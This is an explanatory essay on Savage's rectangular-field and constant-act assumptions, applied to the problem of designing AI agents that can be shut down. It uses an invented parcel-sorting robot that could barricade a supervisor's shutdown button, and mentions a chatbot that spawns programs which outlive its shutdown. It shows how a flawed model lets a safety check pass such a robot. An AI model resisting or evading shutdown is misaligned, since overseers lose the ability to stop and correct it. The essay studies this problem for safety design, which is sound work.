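# Savage's rectangular-field and constant-act assumptions for agents that can be shut down

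## Savage's theorem and an agent with a shutdown button

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. One of its best-known results is a theorem that the American statistician Leonard J. Savage published in 1954. The theorem starts only from an agent's preferences among possible courses of action. If those preferences meet certain conditions, they determine how probable the agent considers each way the world might be and how strongly it wants each possible result (its utilities). Theorems of this type are called representation theorems. They show that any agent whose preferences meet the stated conditions can be described as maximising some quantity, in this case expected utility.

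Savage's proof assumes, among other conditions, that the agent ranks a very large collection of imaginary options, many of which nobody could carry out. This assumption is awkward in ordinary cases, and more so for a machine that can be switched off, because in some of these options the machine is still working in a situation where it has already stopped.

### States, consequences and acts

A state describes everything relevant that the agent's choice does not settle. A consequence describes everything about the outcome that the agent cares about. An act, in Savage's sense, is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1954, revised 1972) introduces these three ideas with an example. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelette. You must either use or waste a sixth, unbroken egg without knowing whether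 it is good.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, the cells are consequences and the rows are acts. Savage identified each act with its row, so two rows with the same entry in every column count as one act. "Break into bowl" is just a name for the function that sends *good* to a six-egg omelette and *rotten* to no omelette.

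Savage considered two problems with this table. First, a cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils the other five, in which case no single consequence belongs in the cell. Savage solved this by adding states. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the others, so the table has four columns and each cell has a definite entry. Second, one decision often leads to another, since a cook who ruins the omelette must decide what else to have for breakfast. Savage solved this by treating a whole plan, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", as one act. He admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic this way, and meant the theory for problems already cut down to a manageable size. Enlarging acts in this way suits a machine that someone may interrupt halfway through its work, because a plan for the whole run, including any interruption,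 is a single row of the table.

Preference is a relation between acts. Loosely, an agent prefers act *f* to act *g* if it would choose *f* when those two were the only options. The theory starts from this relation alone and derives all its claims about belief and desire from it.

### What the theorem delivers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the result in three parts. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, then:

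- a unique probability function *P* represents the agent's confidence in the various states;
- a utility function *u*, unique up to a positive linear transformation, represents the strength of its desires for consequences;
- the agent weakly prefers *g* to *f* exactly when the expected utility of *g* is at least as high as that of *f*.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, with the probabilities of the states as weights:

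U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s), summed over all states s.

"Unique up to a positive linear transformation" means that the scale and the zero point are arbitrary and everything else is fixed, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If *u* represents the agent's desires, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. In the encyclopedia's example of three holidays, Amsterdam has utility 0, Cardiff 1 and Bangkok 3/4, but they could equally well have utilities 1, 5 and 4. On either scale, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from the worst holiday to the best, so the numbers measure the relative size of the gaps between consequences.

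Savage used another example with eggs to show how preferences can reveal probabilities. A man has a brown egg and a white egg. Someone offers him a dollar if he names one of them and it turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, it is reasonable to conclude that he thinks it is more likely to be good, because the prize is the same either way and only his beliefs can explain the choice. To get exact probabilities from such comparisons, Savage needed the states to be finely divisible, into events (sets of states) as improbable as one likes. Each column in a two-column table therefore stands for a whole set of states.

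Savage's theorem does not require the agent to calculate expected utility. A second encyclopedia entry, also called *Decision Theory*, stresses that rational agents need only act *as if* they maximise expected utility and need not even have the concept. That makes the theorem attractive for artificial agents, whose choices we can observe even though their inner workings may be obscure.

Savage's theorem rests on seven postulates about preference, the first of which requires preference to be a complete and transitive ordering. It also rests on an assumption, not among the seven, about which acts there are for the agent to rank.

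### Two assumptions about which acts there are

The stronger version of this extra assumption, which the philosopher John Broome named the rectangular field assumption, is that the agent has preferences over every function from states to consequences. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) lists it as an additional postulate, "P0", ahead of Savage's own. If *S* is the set of states and *C* the set of consequences, the set of acts is *C*^*S*, which contains every way of filling in a row. The omelette table has two states and six consequences, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible rows. The theorem requires a ranking of all 36, although Savage's cook is considering only three.

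The weaker version concerns constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. In the kitchen, the constant act for "six-egg omelette" yields a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Savage started with preferences between acts and used constant acts to extend them to consequences. One consequence is at least as good as another if the agent ranks the act that always yields the first at least as high as the act that always yields the second. The constant-act assumption is that every consequence has a constant act that yields it. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage tacitly assumed this when he assigned utilities to consequences in his proof.

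The rectangular field assumption implies the constant-act assumption. For any consequence *c*, the rule that assigns *c* to every state is a function from states to consequences, so it belongs to the rectangular field, and it is the constant act for *c*.

The constant-act assumption does not imply the rectangular-field assumption. If there are two states and two consequences, *a* and *b*, and the only acts are "always *a*" and "always *b*", then every consequence has its constant act. But two of the four possible functions from states to consequences are missing, the ones that give *a* in one state and *b* in the other.

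These acts come from an operation that Gaifman and Liu call "cut and paste". Given two acts *f* and *g* and an event *E*, it forms a new act, written *f*|*E* + *g*|*Ē*, that agrees with *f* on *E* and with *g* on *Ē*, the set of states outside *E*. In their later paper, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu observe that Savage assumed, again without stating it, that pasting two acts together always yields another act.

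Constant acts and cut and paste between them produce every act with finitely many consequences. Let *f* be such an act, with consequences x₁, …, xₙ, and let Eᵢ be the event that contains just those states in which *f* yields xᵢ. These events do not overlap, and together they cover all the states. Within Eᵢ the act *f* never yields anything but xᵢ, so there it coincides with the constant act for xᵢ. Pasting the *n* constant acts together, each on its own event, therefore gives back *f*:

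f = c₁|E₁ + c₂|E₂ + … + cₙ|Eₙ, where cᵢ is the constant act for xᵢ.

The act "break into bowl" matches the constant act for a six-egg omelette in the state *good* and the constant act for five wasted eggs in the state *rotten*.

Assuming only constant acts and free pasting is therefore not much weaker in practice than assuming the entire rectangular field. If the list of consequences is finite, constant acts and free pasting already yield the entire field. The two assumptions differ only when an act can have infinitely many different consequences, because no finite number of pastings can build such an act. Anyone who denies that some row with finitely many consequences is a genuine object of preference must therefore also deny either that all the constant acts that make it up are genuine or that the pasting is legitimate.

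Defenders can treat all this as an idealisation, as the second encyclopedia entry does, though it notes that real agents can seldom bring such acts about. Bradley follows the philosopher James Joyce in classing the rectangular field assumption as structural, rather than as a requirement of rationality. It makes the proof easier by requiring a rich set of acts. An agent with no preferences over some of these functions has made no mistake, but the theorem as it stands does not apply to it.

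### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, describes an engineering difficulty that an earlier group of researchers, Soares and colleagues, had posed in 2015. It is the problem of designing artificial agents that

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

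An agent that meets the first two conditions is a shutdownable agent. The third keeps the problem from being trivial, since a machine that never does anything would satisfy the other two. Thornley worries that if shutdownable agents are useless, developers will build useful ones that resist shutdown. The problem does not arise for some existing systems, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not model the possibility that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about the button and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down also depends on what the agent wants. An agent that would rather keep running has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that would rather shut down has a reason to get someone to press it, so the second condition forbids both.

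Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on the agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions lead to shutdownable behaviour, and a way of training agents to satisfy them. Savage's theorem also starts from conditions on preferences. If a representation theorem covers the agent, its preferences determine how likely it thinks it is that the button will be pressed and how much it minds shutting down. Otherwise, any probability or utility attributed to the agent needs some other justification.

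The two literatures use the word "state" differently. In Thornley's paper, as in much of machine learning, a state is the condition of the environment at a particular moment, and an agent passes through many of them. In Savage's theory, a state covers the whole period of interest and does not change as the agent acts.

### A parcel-sorting robot

In an invented example, a robot sorts parcels for up to two hours. After the first hour, a supervisor may press a button that shuts the robot down at once. Nothing the robot does affects whether she presses it. The robot cares only about how long it runs and how many parcels it sorts. D-*n* means "shut down after one hour with *n* parcels sorted", and O-*n* means "ran for two hours with *n* parcels sorted". Before it starts, the robot chooses among three work plans. Under Steady, it keeps an even pace. Under Front-load, it hurries at first, which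 drains its battery. Under Late start, it spends most of the first hour arranging the bins, which lets it sort faster in the second.

| Act | Button pressed | Button not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | D10 | O20 |
| Front-load | D14 | O18 |
| Late start | D4 | O30 |

Suppose first that the robot's utility is the number of parcels, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the button being pressed. The expected utilities are 20 − 10*p* for Steady, 18 − 4*p* for Front-load and 30 − 26*p* for Late start. Late start is best when *p* is below 6/11, Front-load is best above that, and Steady is never best.

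Savage's theorem works in the opposite direction, from a ranking of acts to probabilities and utilities. A ranking of a rich enough set of acts can determine both, but three acts are far too few. Suppose an observer learns that the robot prefers Late start to Front-load and Front-load to Steady. This ranking fits a probability of 1/2 for a press, with utility equal to the number of parcels, which gives expected utilities of 17, 16 and 15. It also fits a probability of 9/10 if the utility of O30 is 120 and the other utilities are unchanged, which gives 15.6, 14.4 and 11. The observer therefore can't tell whether the robot thinks the supervisor is as likely as not to stop it or nearly certain to. Gaifman and Liu make the same observation about the cook, whose ranking of three acts cannot determine his probabilities and utilities.

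The robot's table has six consequences and two states, so the rectangular field again contains 36 functions. Three are the work plans (Steady, Front-load and Late start), and six are constant acts. The constant act for O30 assigns thirty parcels and two full hours of running to both states, even though the robot stops after one hour if the supervisor presses the button. Savage's theorem requires the robot to rank this act against all the others, but it is unclear what getting O30 would mean in the state where she presses the button.

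## Deciding whether shutdown belongs to the state or to the consequence

In Savage's scheme, shutdown could be part of the state or part of the consequence. The parcel robot has preferences about how long it runs, so its running time has to be part of the consequence. But if pressing the button stops the robot whatever it does, the state also determines its running time. Whether the constant act for O30 makes sense depends on whether the modeller makes running time depend on the state alone or on both the state and the act.

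### Two models of the robot

Model A is the robot's original table, with the states "button pressed" and "button not pressed". The state alone determines whether there is a second hour, so the description "keep operating in every state" contradicts itself, because it requires the robot to keep running after a press that has already stopped it. Making the robot stronger or more cunning would not remove the contradiction.

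Now suppose that the robot can interfere with the button. It can block the supervisor, say by pushing a pallet against the control-room door, or it can press the button itself at the end of the first hour. Both methods always work, and each takes as long as sorting one parcel. In model B the states are "supervisor wants to press" and "supervisor does not want to press". If the robot doesn't interfere, she presses the button only if she wants to, and always does if she wants to.

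| Act | Supervisor wants to press | Supervisor does not want to press |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | D10 | O20 |
| Front-load | D14 | O18 |
| Late start | D4 | O30 |
| Block with Late start | O29 | O29 |
| Press with Front-load | D13 | D13 |

The robot has nine acts because it can combine each of the three plans with either kind of interference or with none. The four missing from the table sort fewer parcels. Block with Steady, for example, gives O19 in both states.

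Block with Late start and Press with Front-load are constant acts that the robot can choose. Such acts also exist outside invented examples. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013) call them "sure actions" in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*. In their paper, an investor has a sure action for every payoff exactly when the market offers a risk-free portfolio.

In model B, "keep operating in every state" means that the robot gets its second hour even when the supervisor wants to stop it, so it describes successful resistance to shutdown. The constant act for O30 is also coherent here, since it describes a robot that blocks the button without losing a parcel. But that act isn't available to this robot, which can't block the button without losing one.

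In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann raised a similar difficulty in a letter to Savage, about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation and for whom money would be worthless if she died. If the states are "she lives" and "she dies", the constant act for "she lives" has her alive in the state in which she is dead. Savage replied that he could contemplate that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, finds this far-fetched and blames the choice of states, because her death is also a consequence. He proposes states that record how she would fare with surgery and without it. The constant act then describes a treatment, not yet invented, that would save her where the present options fail, and a husband can imagine that without contradiction. Moving from model A to model B makes the same change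 for the robot, except that the robot already has an act that prevents shutdown.

### Why the state must not depend on the act

Model A was right for the robot as first described, because nothing it did affected whether the supervisor pressed the button. Once the robot can block her, for example by barricading the control room, "pressed" and "not pressed" no longer qualify as states, because its choice affects which one occurs. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, requires that the agent's actions not affect which state occurs, and Battigalli and colleagues likewise place the uncertain factors outside the agent's control.

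In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the resulting mistake with an argument for not paying taxes, which he uses against one method of training shutdownable agents. Either you will go to jail for non-payment or you won't, and in both cases you will wish you had kept your money, so you should not pay. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely.

Decision theorists call this pattern dominance reasoning, which means choosing one act over another because its consequence is better in every state. A modeller who keeps model A for the robot that can interfere has to enter a consequence in the "pressed" column for Block with Late start, even though blocking ensures that nobody presses. The obvious entry is D3, for a robot that put effort into blocking and shut down anyway.

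| Act | Button pressed | Button not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | D4 | O30 |
| Block with Late start | D3 | O29 |
| Front-load | D14 | O18 |
| Press with Front-load | D13 | O17 |

Leaving the button alone is now one parcel better in each column, for both plans. The modeller would conclude that the robot never interferes, however strongly it prefers to keep running or to shut down, as long as it prefers more parcels to fewer over the same running time. A safety check based on this table would pass a robot that may well barricade the door.

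Suppose utility is the number of parcels, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the supervisor wants to press. Late start has an expected utility of 17 and Block with Late start has 29, so Block with Late start is much better, even though it looked worse in both columns.

The algebra shows where the reasoning fails. When the probabilities of the states are the same for both acts,

U(f) − U(g) = Σ [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] × P(s).

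If *f* has the better consequence in every state, every bracket is positive, and so is the sum. But if the act influences the state, each act has its own probabilities, P_f and P_g, and the difference has a second part:

U(f) − U(g) = Σ [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] × P_f(s) + Σ u(g(s)) × [P_f(s) − P_g(s)].

The second sum measures what the agent gains or loses because *f* makes some states more likely than *g* does. Let *f* be Late start and *g* be Block with Late start. The first sum is 1, for the parcel saved. The second is 3 × 1/2 + 29 × (−1/2) = −13, because not blocking raises the chance of a press from zero to one half. The total is −12, which is 17 − 29, but dominance reasoning uses only the first sum.

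A modeller could keep the columns of model A and give each act its own probabilities, as in the second formula. The arithmetic would be right, but Savage's theorem would no longer provide the probabilities, since it yields one probability function for all acts. The robot also couldn't settle on a single probability for "pressed" without first estimating how likely it is to block, and in Savage's framework an agent has no probabilities for its own acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* criticizes the framework for this, among other things.

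### Interference that can fail

The robot's interference always succeeds, but in Thornley's formal model, as Thorstad sets it out, the agent can only change the probability of a press. If it leaves the button alone, that probability is *g*. Trying to prevent a press lowers it to *f*, and trying to cause one raises it to *h*. Here too, whether the button is pressed depends on the act, so "pressed" cannot be a state. A modeller can still find suitable states by asking what would happen under each option.

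| State | Probability | Prevent | Leave | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A press comes whatever the agent does | f | shuts down | shuts down | shuts down |
| A press comes unless the agent prevents it | g − f | runs on | shuts down | shuts down |
| A press comes only if the agent tries to cause it | h − g | runs on | runs on | shuts down |
| No press comes whatever the agent does | 1 − h | runs on | runs on | runs on |

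Each option then has the right chance of shutdown. Under Leave, for instance, the chance is *f* + (*g* − *f*) = *g*. The table assumes that trying to prevent a press never provokes one and that trying to cause a press never averts one. Without that assumption there are eight possible patterns instead of four, and *f*, *g* and *h* don't determine their probabilities.

Model B is the special case in which *f* is 0 and *h* is 1. The first and last rows drop out, and the middle two are "supervisor wants to press" and "supervisor does not want to press".

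If *f* is above zero, the robot no longer has a constant act, because Block with Late start now gives D3 in the first state and O29 in the others. The incoherence of model A also returns, because the first state guarantees shutdown whatever the agent does. "Keep operating in every state" was coherent in model B only because no state there ruled out successful resistance.

### States that list what would happen under each act

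Each row of that table lists what would follow from each option. Karni and Schipper both build states this way in general. If *A* is the set of actions and *C* the set of consequences, a state is a function from *A* to *C*, and the full set of states is *C*^*A*. (Savage's acts run the other way, from states to consequences.)

With nine acts and twelve consequences, the robot would have 12⁹ states, more than five billion. Most are absurd, such as those in which Steady yields D14, and Karni lets the agent discard states it considers impossible. Each of the three plans without interference has two possible results, and each of the six acts with interference has one, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In two of these, which are the states of model B, the supervisor behaves the same way under all three plans. In the other six, her behaviour depends on the plan. For example, she might press only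 under Late start.

The method keeps the states independent of the act, even when the supervisor's wishes depend on it, because what she would do under each plan is the same whichever plan the robot picks. It also reveals any possibilities that a shorter list of states leaves out.

One drawback is that nobody ever observes the whole state. In Karni's example, a patient who has surgery at one hospital cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at another. Similarly, a robot that chooses Steady never learns whether Late start would have led to a press, so nobody could settle a bet on that.

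The method also creates a problem for constant acts. Schipper takes two actions, owning a firm or not owning it, and two payoffs, $100 and $0. In one of the four resulting states, neither action pays $100, so an act that pays $100 in every state contradicts that state. Every constant act on the full set of states contradicts at least one state in this way, and only 4 of the 16 functions from states to payoffs in his example are coherent. One could add an imaginary action that always pays $100, much as Karni adds an imaginary treatment. Schipper objects that the extra action creates more states, and that some acts on the enlarged set are again incoherent. Karni's imaginary treatment avoids this problem for the consequence "she lives" only because he stipulates that the treatment cannot fail.

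The robot needs no imaginary action for O29, since Block with Late start yields it in all eight states, but it would need one for O30. If the supervisor would press under Late start, none of the nine acts yields O30, so O30 cannot occur in a state that specifies all their results. Model B allowed the constant act for O30 because its states did not specify what the robot would lose by blocking.

### Choosing a model

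For most purposes a modeller can start with simple states and add detail only where the act turns out to matter:

1. List the steps that lead to shutdown, and mark those the agent can influence.
2. Take the marked steps out of the state. Put those the agent cares about into the consequence.
3. Check again that no act affects which of the remaining states obtains, and that the consequences still cover everything the agent cares about.

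For the first step, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) offers a useful model of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The model separates the person's values, the person's request, the chatbot's decision whether to obey, and the shutdown itself. The last two can differ because a chatbot that obeys may have created other programs that keep running, and a person may unplug one that disobeys. The chatbot can influence the request by steering the conversation, so the request cannot be part of the state. The person's values are a better candidate, unless the conversation changes those too.

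For the original robot, the second step leaves the button press in the state, which gives model A. If the robot can block or press the button, the supervisor's wish replaces the press in the state, which gives model B.

After the final check, the modeller may have to return to the second step. Under Late start the robot sorts only four parcels in the first hour, and a supervisor watching it arrange bins might decide it was faulty. Whether she wanted to press would then depend on the robot's plan, and the modeller would need the eight states that specify what she would do under each plan.

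The consequences may need revision as well. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects human preferences will not be indifferent to whether it has defied a request to shut down. If the robot cares about the supervisor's wishes in this way, O29 has to be split into "O29 against her wishes" and "O29 with no objection from her". Block with Late start yields the first in one state and the second in the other, so it is no longer a constant act. Model B then has incoherent acts too, such as the constant act for "O29 against her wishes", which has the robot defying her even in the state where she is content to let it run.

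## Testing whether "keep operating where shutdown happens" is a coherent act

In model A, a press stops the robot after one hour, whatever the robot does. Power cuts and breakdowns don't occur, so without a press the robot runs for two hours. An act is coherent if each of its consequences is logically compatible with the state in which it occurs, and incoherent otherwise. We can test an act by checking whether each entry in its row could be true in a world that fits the column heading.

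"Keep operating in every state" fails in its first cell, which has the robot running for two hours under the heading "button pressed".

### Nine coherent acts out of thirty-six

Each state is compatible with three of the six consequences:

- button pressed: D4, D10, D14
- button not pressed: O18, O20, O30

A coherent act assigns each state a consequence from that state's list, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 coherent acts. The other 27 functions assign at least one state a consequence that is not on its list.

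| Entry if pressed | Entry if not pressed | Number of acts | Bad cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | O | 9 | none |
| O | O | 9 | pressed |
| D | D | 9 | not pressed |
| O | D | 9 | both |

The constant act for a consequence is coherent only if that consequence is compatible with every state. The two lists share no consequence, so none of the six constant acts is coherent. The constant acts for O18, O20 and O30 assign an incompatible consequence if the supervisor presses the button, and those for D4, D10 and D14 do so if she doesn't. Schipper defines coherence slightly differently, requiring that in each state some action would yield the consequence the act assigns there. In model A, the same nine acts are coherent under his definition, because the three work plans yield exactly the consequences on the two lists.

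Constant acts are also incoherent in any model where consequences include the running time, the state alone determines that time, and at least two states have different running times. No consequence can occur in both of those states, but a constant act must give the same consequence in every state.

Extra opportunities for shutdown also reduce the share of functions that are coherent acts. Suppose the robot works for up to three hours and the supervisor can stop it after one hour, after two, or not at all. If each running time allows three different parcel counts, there are three states and nine consequences, which give 9³ = 729 functions, of which 3³ = 27 are coherent. In general, with *k* possible running times, one state for each and *m* consequences for each, there are (*km*)^*k* functions and *m*^*k* coherent acts, so the coherent share is 1/*k*^*k*. That is one in four for two running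 times, one in 27 for three, and one in ten billion for ten.

### Coherent acts that the robot cannot choose

Steady, Front-load and Late start are three of the nine coherent acts. To see what is wrong with the other six, assume that these plans give the highest totals the robot can reach after each first hour. If it sorts 4 parcels in the first hour, its total can be at most 30. If it sorts 10, the maximum is 20, and if it sorts 14, which drains its battery, the maximum is 18.

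| If pressed | O18 if not pressed | O20 if not pressed | O30 if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | missing from the menu | missing from the menu | Late start |
| D10 | missing from the menu | Steady | needs foresight |
| D14 | Front-load | needs foresight | needs foresight |

"D10 if pressed, O18 if not" is merely missing from the robot's menu. The robot could keep an even pace for the first hour and then sort eight parcels in the second instead of ten. A programmer could easily add this plan.

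To carry out "D14 if pressed, O30 if not", the robot would need to know in advance whether the supervisor will press the button. To have 14 parcels sorted by the time of the press, it must hurry from the start, but to reach 30, it must spend most of the first hour arranging the bins. The obstacle is due to this robot's battery and what it knows. Foresight or a bigger battery would remove it, since there is no contradiction in sorting 14 parcels in one hour and 16 in the next.

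A contradictory act is different, because neither a better battery nor better information would make it possible. Even a robot that knew the supervisor would press the button could not run for two hours after she had shut it down.

Schipper suggests treating coherent acts that no single action produces as contracts that assign different actions to different states. Suppose the supervisor decides in the morning whether she will press the button and tells the foreman, who then starts the robot on Front-load if she will and on Late start if she won't. The robot could prefer this arrangement to Steady, and somebody could offer it the choice. The arrangement gives the robot no new power over the button, so the states remain independent of what it does.

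How much an observer can learn from the robot's choices depends on whether such contracts count as options. Bradley describes options as actions that the agent can either perform or forgo. By that standard the robot has three options, which give three pairs to compare. The nine coherent acts give 36 pairs, and the full set of 36 functions gives 630. Schipper discusses theorists who held that only comparisons between the original actions are observable, and he replies that an agent could also choose among the remaining coherent acts. That seems right for the robot, if somebody can arrange the contracts. But the other 594 comparisons each involve at least one contradictory act.

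### Savage's reply to Aumann

The usual defence of ranking such acts is that preferences can be hypothetical. People have preferences about things that nobody will ever offer them, and a theory that ignored these would miss much of what they want. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) argues that theorists need such preferences, using a version of Aumann's example in which a man's wife faces a dangerous operation and the man is a surgeon. A decision theorist offers him bets on whether she will survive, to find out how likely he thinks it is. If money would mean less to him after her death, his bets are a poor guide to his beliefs. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution to this problem must use preferences that go beyond choices.

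This is a good reason not to dismiss an act just because the agent cannot choose it, but it doesn't show that an agent can rank contradictions. In Baccelli's version, the consequences are sums of money between 0 and 100. The surgeon could receive any of these whether his wife lives or dies, so every constant act in that example is coherent.

Savage defended the contradictory acts too. Schipper reports that Aumann, in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, complained that Savage's definition of an act lets in nonsense, and gave a blunter example than the operation: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Here the weather is both the state and the consequence, and the act pairs each state with the consequence that belongs to the other. The robot has nine acts of this kind, such as "O30 if pressed, D14 if not", which have a bad cell in both columns.

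Savage replied on 27 January. He thought it fanciful, but not nonsense, to say that you experience sunshine if it rains. He could likewise contemplate the wife's death and her return to her husband in good health. He was not entirely satisfied with such acts, but said he was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". The economist Jacques Drèze reprinted the letters in a 1987 volume of his essays.

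Schipper has some sympathy for this position. He points out that people sign contracts with contradictory clauses, and that some of these end up in court because the parties disagree about what should happen. So an incoherent act is conceivable, and someone might even be observed choosing one. Logicians have also built models with impossible worlds, in which contradictions can hold. But Schipper finds it unclear how to analyse such acts satisfactorily, or how to run an experiment in which people choose among them.

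### Objections to ranking what cannot happen

Peter Fishburn, who wrote a standard account of Savage's proof in 1970, objected that different states may allow different consequences, and that two states may have no possible consequence in common. Gaifman and Liu report that Fishburn knew of no axiomatic system that avoided assuming every state allows the same consequences, and he left the problem open. Model A is an example of his extreme case, since its two lists don't overlap.

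Schipper considers keeping only those states in which every consequence could occur. This removes all incoherent acts, but in model A it also removes both states, because each rules out three of the six consequences. He also considers keeping all the states and ranking only the coherent acts. That works better with cut and paste, since pasting two coherent acts together always gives another. In model A, however, it leaves no constant acts.

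In their later paper, Gaifman and Liu give an example in which a traveller can reach a nearby city by plane or by train. She chooses the plane, but at the airport she finds that the airline has cancelled the flight. "Arrived by plane at the scheduled time" is a possible consequence only if the flight runs as usual. The constant-act assumption still requires her to suppose that she gets this consequence, or at least one she values equally, when the flight is cancelled.

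Gaifman and Liu accept the use of imaginary cases. Decision theorists use them all the time, and most are close enough to reality for anyone to judge. They also allow that the cook could imagine a miracle that makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. They object that he has to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it on a par with real prospects and assign it a utility. Similarly, an agent can easily form the thought "thirty parcels, even though I was shut down after an hour", but it would find it much harder to say whether that would be better or worse than twenty parcels and no press.

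Idealising the agent makes the difficulty worse. Savage's ideal person has unlimited powers of deduction, so they can be uncertain only because they lack facts. A human might rank "O30 if pressed" without noticing the contradiction, but an agent with perfect logic would notice it.

Savage's example of a tennis racket and a bathing suit shows why the contradiction is hard to avoid. In Gaifman and Liu's telling, Jane is going to a picnic that will be near either water or a tennis court, and she can afford either a racket or a suit. If the consequences are simply "owns a suit" and "owns a racket", each can occur in both places, so their constant acts are coherent. But Jane would rather own the suit near water and the racket near a tennis court, and Savage requires that the ranking of consequences not depend on the state.

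Savage therefore described the consequences more fully, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a brand-new racket while the friends swim. Their ranking is stable, but the constant act for the swim now has to give Jane the pleasure of swimming with her friends even in states where she is stuck on the beach with her racket.

The robot faces the same trade-off. "14 parcels sorted" could be true whether or not the supervisor presses the button, but the robot also cares how long it runs. Once the description includes the running time, it fits only one of the two states. One possible repair is to describe consequences less fully, so that they can occur whether or not the robot is shut down.

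Another objection concerns what the agent believes. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes the mathematician Ethan Bolker's statement of the "Bolker objection", that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries they feel cannot occur. The post's example is an act that controls whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. The act involves no contradiction, but an agent who is certain that coins have no such power would still have to rank it. Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that ranks propositions instead of functions from states to consequences.

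Bolker's objection therefore covers more than contradictions. A robot that is certain it will never have foresight could refuse to rank the coherent act "D14 if pressed, O30 if not". This makes the objection too broad for modelling the robot, because the foreman could offer the robot that act as a contract. The objection is more convincing for the contradictory acts, which nobody could offer the robot under any arrangement.

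Gaifman and Liu list other writers who have noted the difficulty with constant acts, including Luce and Krantz (1971), Pratt (1974), Shafer (1986) and Joyce (1999).

### Imagining that the button fails

Savage's defence depends on being able to imagine the consequence occurring in the state, which we can do for some constant acts. Bradley considers someone who could take a bus to an appointment. If she takes it, she pays for a ticket and arrives early if the traffic is light or late if it is heavy. The constant act for "arrive early, pay for a ticket" requires the bus to be early even in heavy traffic. That is unlikely, but perhaps a police escort clears the way for the bus while the traffic remains heavy.

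In model A's first state, the supervisor's press shuts the robot down. The obvious way to make sense of O30 after a press is to suppose that a loose wire stops the button from working, so that the robot could run for two hours and sort thirty parcels. But that is a different state, and the model now needs three columns to include it.

| Act | Pressed, button works | Pressed, button fails | Not pressed |
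|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | D10 | O20 | O20 |
| Front-load | D14 | O18 | O18 |
| Late start | D4 | O30 | O30 |
| Constant act for O30 | O30 | O30 | O30 |

The constant act for O30 still has a bad cell in the first column. There are now 6³ = 216 functions, of which 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 are coherent, and still none of the six constant acts is among them. Adding states for a flat battery in the button or a supervisor who presses the wrong switch would have the same result as long as one column remains in which the press works, because no O consequence can occur in that column.

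A defender could try to avoid the split by making the state vaguer, so that "pressed" means only that the supervisor pushed the button. *States and Contingencies*, by Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, offers some support for vaguer states. It points out that specifying states fully enough to resolve all uncertainty can make preferences impossible to observe, and it introduces "contingencies", which can leave some uncertainty open. If "pressed" leaves open whether the button works, O30 is compatible with it. But Late start then has no single consequence in that column, since the robot might end up with D4 or O30. Savage met this problem with a rotten egg that might or might not spoil the others, and he solved it by splitting the column, which brings back the table above.

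A restart would be the robot's equivalent of the wife's return from death. The supervisor shuts the robot down, someone switches it on again, and it works for a second hour. Since the robot cares only about its total running time and the number of parcels, this could count as O30. But a press then no longer determines how long the robot runs, so the model needs separate states for "pressed and left off" and "pressed and restarted". The constant act for O30 contradicts the "pressed and left off" state.

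Savage's reply is more persuasive for the weather, partly because it changes the wording. Aumann's act has you *get* sunshine if it rains, whereas in Savage's reply you *experience* it. Someone could have the experience of sunshine on a wet day, under a good enough sunlamp. This doesn't conflict with the rain, because the rain is part of the state and the experience is part of the consequence. Similarly, if a robot cared only about what its log recorded, someone could forge an entry showing two hours of running and thirty parcels sorted after the press. The parcel robot cares about the running and the sorting themselves, so a forged log would not give it O30.

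### When hypothetical rankings do harm

Ranking contradictory acts is harmless when the probabilities and utilities are not derived from the ranking. If the robot's designer has programmed it to value parcels and to assign a probability of 1/2 to a press, the constant act for O30 has an expected utility of 30, and "O30 if pressed, D14 if not" has 22. Neither act is possible, but their expected utilities don't affect those of the possible acts. If the designer deletes all 27 incoherent rows, Late start, Front-load and Steady still have expected utilities of 17, 16 and 15.

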